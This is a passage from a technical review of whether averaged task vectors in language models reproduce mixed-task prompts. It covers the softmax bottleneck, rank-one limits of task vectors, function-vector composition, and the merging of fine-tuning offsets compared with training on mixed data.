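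The term a · m is the relevant one for averaged vectors. Within a limited range of m (−3 to 3 for three of the personas, −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two), the log-odds changed linearly even though 20 nonlinear layers followed the injection. This gives some support to the assumption behind the geometric mixture for the ratio of two answers. The linear relationship broke down at large magnitudes, where the probability drifted back to one half, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. An average of two task vectors lies on the segment between them, so it should avoid the worst of the breakdown at large magnitudes, but nobody seems to have checked the log-odds along such a segment.

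All the demonstrations in the persona tests fitted a single persona, so none of the prompts were mixed. The formula extends to mixed prompts because the likelihood behind it depends on how many demonstrations contradict each concept. If a share λ of the demonstrations fits c and the rest fits its opposite, the evidence term becomes γ · N^(1−α) · (2λ − 1). With 60 demonstrations, the invented values of γ and α, and no initial leaning, λ = 0.6 gives log-odds of 1.55, or 4.7 to 1, whereas a calibrated model would give 1.5 to 1.

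This extension predicts an S-curve for mixed prompts as well as for steering, with a steeper curve for longer prompts. But the mixed prompts that Xiong and colleagues tested gave a straighter response than injection did, probably because the formula allows only two explanations, that every demonstration shows c or that every demonstration shows the opposite. Someone who saw 36 demonstrations of one task and 24 of another would reject both explanations and conclude that the prompt mixes the tasks. A language model that responds in proportion to the mix has to represent something equivalent to that third explanation, and the vectors for the two pure tasks don't necessarily contain it.

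### Whether one hidden state can favour two answers

The output layer also limits mixing. A token's logit is the dot product of the final hidden state h and the token's fixed output embedding. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, showed that this prevents some pairs of words from being the two most probable.

Their example starts from a sentence about a jester who has to choose between bowing to the woman and bowing to the king. The embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" roughly form a parallelogram, so that king + woman = queen + man. Taking the dot product with h gives

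h·king + h·woman = h·queen + h·man

If "king" and "woman" both had higher logits than "queen" and "man", their logits would also have a larger sum, which contradicts the equation. So no hidden state can make "king" and "woman" the top two, however large the model. Chang and McCallum prove a general version for any group of words whose embeddings are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a plane through the origin. A second theorem covers groups that are only approximately dependent, as in real models. A hidden state may then rank the desired words highest, but either its norm must be large or the interfering words' logits will be only slightly lower.

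The three-token example has a similar structure. If the third token's embedding is exactly at the midpoint of the two answers' embeddings, its logit is always the average of the two answers' logits, and no state on or off the segment can produce the calibrated output. If the embedding is also offset from the midpoint in some other direction, a state moved along that direction can produce it.

To test the effect, Chang and McCallum fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences that name two words and leave the choice between them open. They froze the output embeddings and tested on pairs absent from the training data. In one sentence, the speaker has been to Paris and Germany and loves one of them more. "Paris" and "Germany" are opposite corners of a parallelogram whose other corners are "France" and "Berlin". GPT-2 gave a probability of 0.893 to "Paris", 0.045 to "France" and only 0.033 to "Germany".

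A mixture of softmaxes handles such pairs better. It derives several vectors from the hidden state, computes a softmax from each, and takes a weighted arithmetic average of the resulting probabilities. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced the method and first argued that a hidden state with too few dimensions can't match the true distribution in every context. On opposite corners, three softmaxes lowered GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of error) from 2.30 to 1.75. On neighbouring corners, such as "king" and "queen", it fell only from 2.11 to 1.87. An improved version by Chang and McCallum gave "Paris" a probability of 0.544 and "Germany" 0.389. On ordinary web text, perplexity fell only slightly, from 18.72 to 18.29, and each batch took about 1.6 times as long.

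Later work has narrowed the theoretical limit. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that an output layer can represent every even split over k tokens if and only if the hidden state has at least 2k dimensions. Six answers therefore need only twelve dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 in Llama-3 8B. However, the proof assumes that the embeddings can be chosen freely and that the logits can grow without limit. A trained model's embeddings are fixed by training, and similar words have similar embeddings in every context, which is the problem *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) describes.

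*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) fitted unconstrained logits of rank 2,560, the hidden dimension of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, to the frequencies with which tokens followed a sample of contexts. These logits could approximate the frequencies well, but the transformer did not take full advantage of that capacity. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, likewise argue that the limit on what a model can express is weaker than it appears, and that the output layer does more harm in training. In the models they measured, the training signal lost 95–99% of its size as it passed back through that layer. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still treats the bottleneck as a partial limit on expression in practice, as well as a problem in training.

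None of this can explain why averaged vectors fall short of mixed prompts. Both runs use the same output layer, and the mixed prompt leaves less probability for other outputs. So there is a final hidden state that does better than the average, and the model reaches it when given the demonstrations. The bottleneck does matter when choosing tasks, because some pairs of answers will have interfering words between them and others won't.

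### A transformer in which averaging works

The arithmetic of logits may suggest that averaged task vectors have to fail, but a counterexample exists. Xiong and colleagues prove that a transformer with seven layers and K attention heads per layer can perform K tasks at once and weight them by their demonstrations. The proof is a construction, with every weight set by hand:

1. **Run each task.** One attention head per task, together with the feed-forward networks, computes what that task would output for the input of every demonstration.
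2. **Compare with the labels.** The network subtracts the actual answer in each demonstration and adds up the absolute differences. If the total is close to zero, a threshold sets an indicator to 1 for that task, and otherwise to 0.
3. **Average the indicators.** An attention head with equal weights on all the answers takes the mean, which is the task's share of the demonstrations, p.
4. **Weight the predictions.** The network runs every task on the query, multiplies each output by a weight based on p, and adds up the results.

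After step 3, the shares of all the tasks form a vector that works much like a task vector. With two tasks, a prompt that shows only task A gives (1, 0), one that shows only task B gives (0, 1), and a mixed prompt gives (λ, 1 − λ), which is the weighted average of the other two. Injecting that average after step 3 would produce the same output as the mixed prompt, so the location claim and the matching claim both hold. This is possible because the later layers multiply each task's finished output by its weight. If they were linear up to the softmax, they would blend the logits instead.

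The weighting is less accurate than the theorem's description suggests. The construction approximates multiplication by p with an attention step, and the weight that results is 1 / (1 + e^(1−2p)):

| Share of the demonstrations, p | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the construction | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

A task with no demonstrations still gets a weight of 0.27. With six equally common tasks, each gets 0.34, and the weights sum to about 2. Xiong and colleagues say that a more exact multiplication is possible, but that they kept this one for brevity and because their experiments showed a sigmoid shape. However, the sigmoid that sets these weights is flatter than a straight line, while averaging logits gives an S-curve that is steeper than one.

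The construction also produces a weighted sum of outputs without applying a softmax. The meaning of that sum depends on how the network encodes answers. If the answers are plain numbers, an even mixture of "copy the first number" and "copy the second" on "37@52=" gives 44.5, which is wrong for both tasks. If each answer has its own coordinate, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can serve directly as probabilities. But a language model would apply a softmax to them as logits, and with one further token at zero, the result would be 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. To get 0.6 and 0.4 back, the network would also need to take logarithms of the weights before the softmax.

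Xiong and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such weights. A language model is also unlikely to learn this design, because it reserves a head in every layer for each task and a separate block of the hidden state for each task's intermediate results. There is room for this with six tasks, but not with the thousands that a pretrained model can do.

Training can fail to find weights that solve a task even when such weights exist. Godey and Artzi showed this with an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. They can write down transformer weights that represent this language for any number of symbols. But when they trained a model of about 100 million parameters on it, learning became harder as the number of symbols grew. With 131,072 symbols, no learning rate that they tried worked, although each symbol appeared in training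 about 300 times.

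## Tasks that one vector cannot carry

A weighted average of task vectors is itself a single vector, so if no single vector can reproduce the model's output on a mixed-task prompt, no choice of weights will. Several studies have found tasks that a language model performs from a prompt but not from a task vector. Some of these failures are evidence against summarizing a prompt in any single vector, and others only against building that vector by averaging.

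### The task vector as one demonstration

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, a June 2025 preprint, gives the most explicit theory of the limit. It treats an injected task vector as a single demonstration that combines the original ones. Its analysis concerns linear transformers, which are simplified models that omit the softmax from attention.

Each prompt in this setting is a regression problem. A random matrix W turns inputs into outputs, the demonstrations are pairs of x_i and y_i = W·x_i, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. Every demonstration takes up three tokens: the input, a blank that stands for the arrow, and the output. The researchers looked for weights at which the training loss is flat, and found a family that works like this:

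1. The first layer joins each input to its output, so that one token holds the whole pair.
2. The same layer writes a weighted sum of all the pairs at each arrow. This sum is the task vector, with one part for the inputs and one for the outputs.
3. The remaining layers estimate W from the pairs by gradient descent and apply the estimate to the query.

Training does not necessarily end at a point where the loss is flat, but the weights of small trained models closely matched the predicted pattern. Oddly, the sums at the arrows did not make these models more accurate. In the theory, these sums help only when training randomly drops tokens, because they then preserve some information about the lost demonstrations.

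### Why one demonstration gives a rank-one mapping

Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives an estimate of W proportional to

W′ = y_1·x_1ᵀ + y_2·x_2ᵀ + … + y_n·x_nᵀ

Each term is a matrix of rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of y_i. A sum of such terms can have a higher rank, but an injected task vector supplies only one pair and therefore only one term.

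Suppose that (1, 0) stands for lower case and (0, 1) for upper case, and the task is to switch a letter's case. One demonstration maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), and another maps (0, 1) to (1, 0). Their matrices add up to the correct mapping:

```
lower → upper     upper → lower     sum
    0 0               0 1           0 1
    1 0               0 0           1 0
```

A task vector averages the two input-output pairs before the model multiplies input by output. The average input and the average output are both (0.5, 0.5), so their product is a matrix with 0.25 in every position. This matrix turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.25, 0.25), which favours neither case.

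The study proves more generally that a rank-one matrix can swap two vectors x and y only if they are equal or exact opposites. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line, so if the matrix maps x to y and y back to x, then y = c·x for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1.

### A mapping and its inverse in one prompt

To test the prediction on language models, the researchers combined tasks with their inverses into "bijection tasks", in which each prompt includes examples of both a mapping and its inverse. In their example, "a" becomes "A", "B" becomes "b" and "c" becomes "C", and the model must then give the output for "D".

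This is a mixed-task prompt because its demonstrations come from two tasks, but the query determines which task applies. The correct answer to "D" is "d", whatever share of the demonstrations convert upper case to lower case. The study distinguishes these prompts from task superposition for this reason.

With ten demonstrations, Llama-7B had these accuracies:

| Pair of tasks | Vector, each direction alone | Prompt, both directions | Vector, both directions |
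|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 and 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and French | 0.84 and 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| English and Spanish | 0.88 and 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Present and gerund | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Present and past | 0.91 and 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 and 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Copying | | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | | 0.83 | 0.73 |

With the task vector for switching case, the model usually produced the right letter, but it could be in upper or lower case. A vector that always applied one direction would get about half of its single-direction accuracy, or 0.35 to 0.50, and most of the results are close to that. The model also lost accuracy when given the prompt instead of a vector. On present and past tense, its accuracy fell from at least 0.98 in each direction alone to 0.52 when the two were mixed, so some of these mixtures are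 hard for the model even when it sees every demonstration.

The study matches the two exceptions, copying and antonyms, to the two cases its proof allows, y = x and y = −x respectively. The second match is doubtful, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings rather than opposite ones. A simpler explanation for both exceptions is that the model doesn't have to choose a direction for the mapping. For example, "give the opposite" is the same instruction for "happy" and for "sad".

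### How far the rank-one argument reaches

Taken literally, the rank-one limit would rule out far more than bijections. If all outputs lie along one line, a task vector couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", because "A" and "B" lie in different directions. Yet Llama-7B capitalised letters with an accuracy of 0.91. A language model already has many mappings in its weights, and the vector presumably selects one of them, whereas the linear transformer has to work out a new W from each prompt. The researchers reproduced task vectors in linear transformers but tested them only on rank-one matrices, where the vector did about as well as a prompt with one demonstration.

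If a task vector looked like an average demonstration, its output part would be a blend of the answers in the prompt. Todd and colleagues passed function vectors directly through the output layer of GPT-J to see which tokens ranked highest. The country-to-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", as expected if the theory were right, but the English-to-French vector gave nonsense. They also built new vectors to match each function vector's top 100 tokens. For antonyms, the new vector was 4.8% accurate, compared with 48.2% for the original, so the original must contain more than a blend of likely answers.

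The bijection failures could also come from the extraction procedure rather than from rank. Each vector in the main test came from a single prompt with its own dummy query. If the dummy was "k", the hidden state at the last arrow may already have encoded "to uppercase" by the layer where the researchers recorded it. Injecting that state into a run on "D" would then give the wrong case, and with random dummies this would happen about half the time. An experimenter could test this by using only dummies of the same case as the real query. If accuracy recovered, the vector would encode one direction of the mapping, set by the dummy query, and the failures would come from reusing it on queries that need the other direction.

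On either explanation, bijections are evidence against using one vector for every query. The vectors that failed came directly from mixed prompts, so the loss already appears between conditions (a) and (b) of the three-way comparison. An average of the "to uppercase" and "to lowercase" vectors with a fixed λ would have the same problem, because λ would need to be 1 for lower-case queries and 0 for upper-case ones.

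### Tasks that share their inputs

In the mixtures that Xiong and colleagues tested, by contrast, every task applies to every query. The theory is much kinder to averaging in this case. Write v_A as a pair (x_A, y_A), and v_B as (x_B, y_B). Injecting their weighted average into the linear transformer gives

W′ = (λ·y_A + (1 − λ)·y_B) · (λ·x_A + (1 − λ)·x_B)ᵀ

If the two tasks have the same average input x, this becomes λ·y_A·xᵀ + (1 − λ)·y_B·xᵀ, which is the weighted average of the two single-vector mappings. If their average inputs differ, the expansion also contains the cross terms y_A·x_Bᵀ and y_B·x_Aᵀ, which pair one task's inputs with the other's outputs. In the letter example at λ = 0.5, the cross terms are as large as the correct ones, so every entry in the matrix is 0.25.

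The one-demonstration theory predicts that averaging will work poorly on a prompt that mixes "name the capital" for countries with "give the plural" for nouns. It doesn't predict failure on the number pairs or the German and Italian number words that Xiong and colleagues used. But the linear transformer's output is a vector of numbers with no softmax after it, so even an exact average in that model is little evidence about a language model's probabilities.

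### Injecting several vectors

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should act as several. The researchers tested this on prompts that still had a few demonstrations, by overwriting the hidden state at every arrow with a different vector for the same task. Each vector came from its own ten-demonstration prompt. These are the average accuracies of Llama-13B over eight bijection tasks, in per cent:

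| Demonstrations in the prompt | No injection | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 points, with standard deviations of about 1 to 3 points over five trials. In Pythia-12B they added less than one point. The study calls the improvement modest but consistent, although a few translation and grammar results fell slightly. It suggests that the last arrow matters most because only it can attend to the whole prompt.

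The small gain only weakly supports the theory, which in its linear form gives every arrow equal influence. The demonstrations also stayed in the prompt, so the test doesn't show that several vectors can replace them. A more informative test for mixtures would put a "to uppercase" vector at some arrows and a "to lowercase" vector at others. The model would then have access to both pure vectors instead of their average.

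*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* changed its conjecture's name from "Linear Combination" to "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" in the version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Its abstract now describes a single demonstration distilled from the originals, without specifying a linear combination, but keeps the prediction that task vectors fail on high-rank mappings. The linear part has some independent support, since Wang and colleagues found that the contributions of demonstrations roughly add up. But in their results clear demonstrations had more weight than ambiguous ones, whereas the weights in the linear transformer depend only on position.

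### Answers with several parts

One vector may also be too little when the answer itself involves more than one task. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) found that complex tasks relied on several vectors, each specific to a subtask. They tested task vectors on a much larger scale than earlier work, using 3,096 tasks derived from the Alpaca instruction dataset, with 30 input-output pairs for each. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors worked best at an intermediate layer, such as the 15th, and their performance varied strongly with the type of task.

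*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* examined where such vectors form. In one of its tasks, the input "Gambia, heavy, Game & Watch" has the answer "Banjul, light, Nintendo", so the model has to give a capital, an antonym and a company in turn. The colon vector covers only the first of these subtasks. Patching the commas gave these results across three Gemma 3 models and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters:

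| Source of the vector patched at a comma | Accuracy on the next output | Accuracy on any remaining output |
|---|---|---|
| Colon before the answer | 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.000 to 0.014 |
| Matching comma in a full prompt | 0.198 to 0.455 | 0.001 to 0.016 |

The vector from a comma therefore helps with the next subtask and almost nothing after it. Answer length does not fully explain this, because the colon vector supported the entire answer in some tasks that repeated one operation or rearranged a list. The models seem to represent a separate subtask only when the answer requires it.

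This is evidence against any summary taken from a single position when the answer has several independent parts. Averaging also loses the order of the tasks, because ½·v_A + ½·v_B is the same vector whether task A or task B should come first. Neither limit applies to the start of an answer to an ordinary mixed-task prompt, where performing any one of the tasks is acceptable. The just-in-time study itself cites Xiong and colleagues' finding that one representation can hold several possible outcomes.

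A single vector also worked poorly on some tasks with one-word answers. Among 14 simple tasks, two asked the model to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The Gemma models got much better at counting with more demonstrations, but vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy. The researchers suspect that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and that one vector may not capture or restart that process.

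Another result from the same study counts against averaging in particular. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the vector for antonyms was similar but not identical to the vector for antonyms as the first part of a longer task, though both supported the same answers. Part of the difference may come from the vocabulary of the later subtasks. But like the changed values that Wang and colleagues measured, the difference suggests that single-task vectors may be the wrong ones to average.

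The study also found that a hidden state can be enough to identify a task but not to make the model perform it. Linear classifiers could identify the task almost perfectly from the hidden states of formatting tokens throughout a prompt. But when the researchers patched those states into bare queries, most had almost no effect, and the exception was the state at the colon just before the answer. Xiong and colleagues plotted states from a position that does make the model perform the task when injected, so their projection is more reliable. Still, a state's position between task clusters may partly reflect information that doesn't affect the output.

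### Adding function vectors to compose tasks

The best-known success of task-vector arithmetic is composition, which Todd and colleagues tested in 2023. Their tasks take a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". "First-copy" returns "Italy", "first-capital" returns "Rome", and "last-copy" returns "France". They extracted a function vector for each and combined them into a vector for "last-capital", whose answer is "Paris":

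v* = v(first-capital) + v(last-copy) − v(first-copy)

The sum of the first two vectors includes the intended parts along with "first" and "copy", and subtracting the "first-copy" vector removes those two. The four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, with v* opposite "first-copy".

They did the same for other tasks and measured accuracy in GPT-J. The columns compare a ten-demonstration prompt for the composed task, the function vector from such prompts, and the sum v*:

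| Task on the last item | Prompt | Extracted vector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Present to past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

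The sum did better than the prompt on three tasks but failed almost completely on antonyms and French. It also did poorly on past tenses and plurals, although GPT-J could do both from a prompt about 90% of the time. GPT-J dates from 2021, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

In the table, the sum had four times the accuracy on country to capital of the vector that Todd and colleagues extracted from prompts for that task. A single vector could therefore carry more of the task than their extraction found. This affects how to interpret every failure in this section. A failed bijection vector, for example, shows that the standard procedure found no good vector, but one may still exist.

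*On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision–Language Models* (2026) found that adding the vectors of subtasks approximates the vector of a complex visual reasoning task. Its abstract attributes this to a "superposition" of subtask components, which here means that parts of one task add together, not that the model spreads probability over the answers to several tasks.

### Why composition doesn't settle mixture

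Tests of composition measure only accuracy, which can be high even when the output distribution is wrong, and v* is not a convex combination. Successful composition can even imply that averaging fails. Rearranging the formula for v* gives

½·v(first-capital) + ½·v(last-copy) = ½·v(first-copy) + ½·v*

The same vector is thus the even average of two different pairs of tasks. On the list that starts with Italy and ends with France, the model should split its probability between "Rome" and "France" when the prompt mixes "first-capital" and "last-copy", and between "Italy" and "Paris" when it mixes "first-copy" and "last-capital". Injecting the vector produces only one distribution for this list, so it can't match the model's output on both prompts.

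The argument is strongest where v* works well, as it does for capitalising the first letter, but it applies only to averaging. The hidden states of the two mixed prompts could differ in a direction missing from the averages, and a vector taken from each prompt could then reproduce that prompt's output. No one seems to have tested this, though the tasks that Todd and colleagues already built would be enough to do so.

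### The parts of a task vector

The parallelogram suggests that a function vector has separate parts for choosing an item and transforming it. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) looked for these parts directly, mainly in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 1. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

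When the autoencoders were applied directly to task vectors, they returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vectors worked less well. One proposed reason is that a task vector is an average over many runs, so it doesn't resemble the hidden state of any one run. An average of two task vectors would presumably have the same problem.

They therefore adjusted the feature weights so that the rebuilt vector made the model perform the task on bare queries, with a penalty that pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. Across several Gemma models, this removed 50–80% of the features and kept the vector's effect. Many of the remaining features were what they call task-execution features, which in ordinary text are most active just before a task is complete. The antonym feature, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Injecting one such feature usually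 helped with one task and had little effect on unrelated ones.

Translation was different. The translation tasks shared a generic feature and needed another one to specify the language. If Llama-3 8B handles number words in a similar way, the vectors that Xiong and colleagues averaged have the form

v(German) = t + g and v(Italian) = t + i

where t is the shared translation part. The even average is t + ½·g + ½·i. It has the full instruction to translate but only half of each instruction about the language, which might be one reason why so much probability went to other outputs.

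This explanation is speculative because it applies a finding about one model to another model and a slightly different task. An experimenter could test it by injecting t + g + i, which keeps both language parts at full strength. The three-token example from the mathematics of logits illustrates the expected result if the later layers are linear. With (0, 0, 3) as the shared part, (6, 0, 0) as the German part and (0, 6, 0) as the Italian part, the average has logits of (3, 3, 3) and gives each token a third of the probability. The full-strength sum has logits of (6, 6, 3), which give each correct answer a probability of about 0.49 and the third token only 0.02. If the real model behaved similarly, one vector would be enough for the mixture, and the problem would be the averaging.

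## The same question for fine-tuning offsets

A prompt can give a language model a task for a single run, and fine-tuning can give it the same task permanently by changing its weights. In both cases, the question is whether averaging single-task vectors or weights has the same effect as mixing the tasks. For weights, researchers have directly compared averages of single-task models with models trained on mixed data.

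### Offsets and their weighted sums

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the fine-tuning offset of task i as

τ_i = θ_i − θ

where θ stands for the original weights and θ_i for the weights after fine-tuning on that task. A merged model adds several offsets to the original, each with its own coefficient:

θ_merged = θ + λ_1·τ_1 + λ_2·τ_2 + …

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" chose the scale of the sum on validation data, so the coefficients need not sum to one. In its image classification experiments, a model with two offsets added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. A model with all eight offsets added kept 91.2%.

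When the coefficients for two tasks sum to one, the original weights cancel and the merged model is λ·θ_A + (1 − λ)·θ_B, a weighted average of the two fine-tuned models. The parallel question is whether this merged model behaves like a single model fine-tuned on a mix of data, with a fraction λ from task A and the rest from task B.

### Small offsets add logits

For one fixed input, let z(θ) be the model's logits. If the offset τ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

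z(θ + τ) ≈ z(θ) + J·τ

where J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight. The term J·τ is linear in τ, so the effects of several offsets add up. With z_0 for the original logits, and z_A and z_B for those of the fine-tuned models,

z_merged ≈ z_0 + λ_A·(z_A − z_0) + λ_B·(z_B − z_0)

If the coefficients sum to one, this is a weighted average of logits, and the output is a geometric mixture, as it is when activations are averaged in a linear model. If both coefficients are one, each token's probability is proportional to p_A · p_B / p_0.

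In the second case, a token that only one offset affects keeps more of its probability. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.50 under task A and 0.01 under both task B and the original model. Before normalisation, the full sum gives it 0.50, while an even average gives it √(0.50 × 0.01) ≈ 0.07.

Training on mixed data for long enough leads to a different result, an arithmetic mixture of the tasks' outputs. The usual loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of the answers. If three quarters of the examples for an input have task A's answer and the rest have task B's, the best output gives the two answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

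A tiny model shows how the two outcomes separate. Its only weights are three logits that start at zero, one each for task A's answer, task B's answer and a wrong token. Gradient descent trains one copy on task A, one on task B and one on a mixture with λ = 0.75, all for the same number of steps. The table compares the odds of A's answer to B's:

| Training | Own answer's probability, single-task model | Odds, merged model | Odds, model trained on the mixture |
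|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.40 | 1.15 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 |
| Long | 0.995 | 20 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

After short training the two models agree, because the gradient of the mixed loss is the weighted average of the single-task gradients. With longer training, the single-task copies keep widening the gap between the two answers, while the copy trained on the mixture levels off near a ratio of 3 to 1. The logits here are exactly linear in the weights, so merging matches mixed training only if the training is also short.

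Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, carry the comparison to the next order for a general network. Write g for a task's gradient at the original weights, H for the curvature of its loss there, η for the learning rate and T for the number of steps. The first-order terms of the merged and mixture-trained weights are identical. For two tasks, the difference between their second-order terms simplifies to

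½·(ηT)² · λ(1 − λ) · (H_A − H_B)·(g_A − g_B)

The discrepancy therefore grows with the square of the training length and is largest for an even mixture. It vanishes if the tasks have the same gradient or the same curvature. The three-logit model starts with equal curvatures, so its discrepancy comes from higher-order terms. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments in *MergeMix* used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Even the first-order match is only approximate with AdamW.

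### Real fine-tuning is not linear

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested the linear approximation on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it on eight image tasks in the ordinary way, then applied the offsets to the network's first-order expansion instead of the network itself. Accuracy on single tasks dropped significantly at every model size, so the fine-tuning had left the linear regime.

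They also trained the expansion directly, which makes the logits exactly linear in the offsets. These are the results for the smallest model with all eight offsets added:

| Training and network | Average accuracy | Relative to single-task models |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no offsets | 48.4% | |
| Ordinary offsets, ordinary network | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary offsets, linearised network | 57.1% | 81.9% |
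| Linearised training, linearised network | 76.5% | 85.4% |

Merging in the ordinary network beat merging in its linear expansion by 14 points, so linearity cannot explain why ordinary merging works. Training in the linear regime did help, but the merged model still lost about 15% of the single-task accuracy, because an offset can disturb the logits on another task's inputs even when the offsets' effects add exactly.

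Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that merging depends on a different property, weight disentanglement, which means that each offset changes the output only on its own task's inputs. The response to an offset can be arbitrarily nonlinear, provided the offsets don't interact. In CLIP, the property held best for small coefficients and failed when both coefficients were above one.

This definition requires tasks with separate inputs, such as photographs of cars and satellite images. In a mixed-task prompt, "Japan" is a valid input for both tasks, so both offsets have to act on it at once. Even perfect disentanglement would not determine how the model's output divides between "Tokyo" and "Japanese".

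### Measuring departures from additivity

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far merged language models depart from additive logits. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For most tests they trained rank-16 adapters, in which the change to each weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices and has rank at most 16. They trained three adapters per task with different random seeds, each on two passes through 3,000 examples.

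For two offsets, they varied both coefficients from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. At each combination (α, β), they compared the merged model's next-token distribution with the prediction

z_add = z(α, 0) + z(0, β) − z(0, 0)

This prediction uses the model's actual logits with each scaled offset applied alone, so it already includes any curvature along a single offset. The merged output differs from it only if the two offsets interact. The interaction ratio R is the average distance between the merged output and the prediction, divided by the average distance between the merged output and the original model's output. Both distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is always finite.

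In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with offsets rescaled to a common length, code prompts gave these ratios:

| Pair of offsets | Interaction ratio R |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.4% |
| Code and math | 2.5% |
| Code and safety | 8.5% |
| Same task, two random seeds | 9.3% |

The "unrelated" value appears to come from pairing a code offset with a random direction of the same length, so it gives little information about offsets from training on two unrelated tasks.

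The last value surprised Zhu and colleagues, who had expected two versions of one task to combine almost additively. They caution that adding two such offsets doubles the displacement along one direction. The ratio therefore reflects both the effect of relatedness and the network's curvature at that larger distance, so they treat 9.3% only as an upper reference point.

Their geometric results complicate that explanation. The 18 offsets in the six-task test pointed in largely independent directions, and offsets of the same task were only slightly more aligned than offsets of different tasks. The sum of two equally long offsets at right angles is about 1.4 times as long as either one. The doubling may therefore apply more to the effect on the output than to the distance in weight space.

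A weighted average avoids the problem, since half of one offset plus half of another doesn't exceed the length of a single offset. But only four of the 36 combinations behind each ratio have coefficients that sum to one, so the published ratios mostly come from sums that are longer or shorter than an average.

The measure also doesn't suit merging methods that do more than add. TIES, for example, drops small weight changes, picks one sign for each weight, and averages only the changes that have this sign. In this study, it shrank the combined displacement to 40–70% of the plain sum's size. The additive prediction then overshot, and the distance between prediction and output grew by a factor of 1.4 to 7. Much of that distance reflects the smaller displacement rather than interference between tasks. A fair test would need a prediction built for the same merging method.

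The results depend heavily on the prompt. On code prompts, the ratio for code and safety was 6.0 points higher than for code and math, but on math prompts the difference was 0.1 points. On another 60 code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when the researchers wrapped the same prompts in the instruction template from training, and rose to 12.5 in a chat template not used in training the adapters. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), a companion preprint, traces the drop to the denominator of R. Templates from training moved the merged model much further from the original, so the same interaction became a smaller fraction.

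### Merging compared with training on the mixture

The three-logit example shows that additive logits would not make a merged model equal to one trained on mixed data, so the two need a direct comparison. Two older studies found that merging did better. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), which balanced safety against general ability, linear merging improved general performance by 8.6% over training on mixed data. *Merge to Mix* (2025) reports that merged image classifiers were on average 6.3% more accurate than models fine-tuned on the corresponding mixtures. These gains are useful in practice, but they also mean that merging did not reproduce the effect of mixed training.

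More recent work uses merging as a low-compute way to choose a data mixture for language models. Wang, Tian and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and one on code, for 25 billion tokens each, and merged them at nine values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. They also trained nine models on mixed data in the same proportions. Benchmark scores followed similar trends in both series, with a consistent offset between them. In a larger test with 12 mixtures of four kinds of data, the ranking of the merged models had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking of the trained models. The method only has to predict which mixture is best, and the researchers say it is not meant to predict absolute scores.

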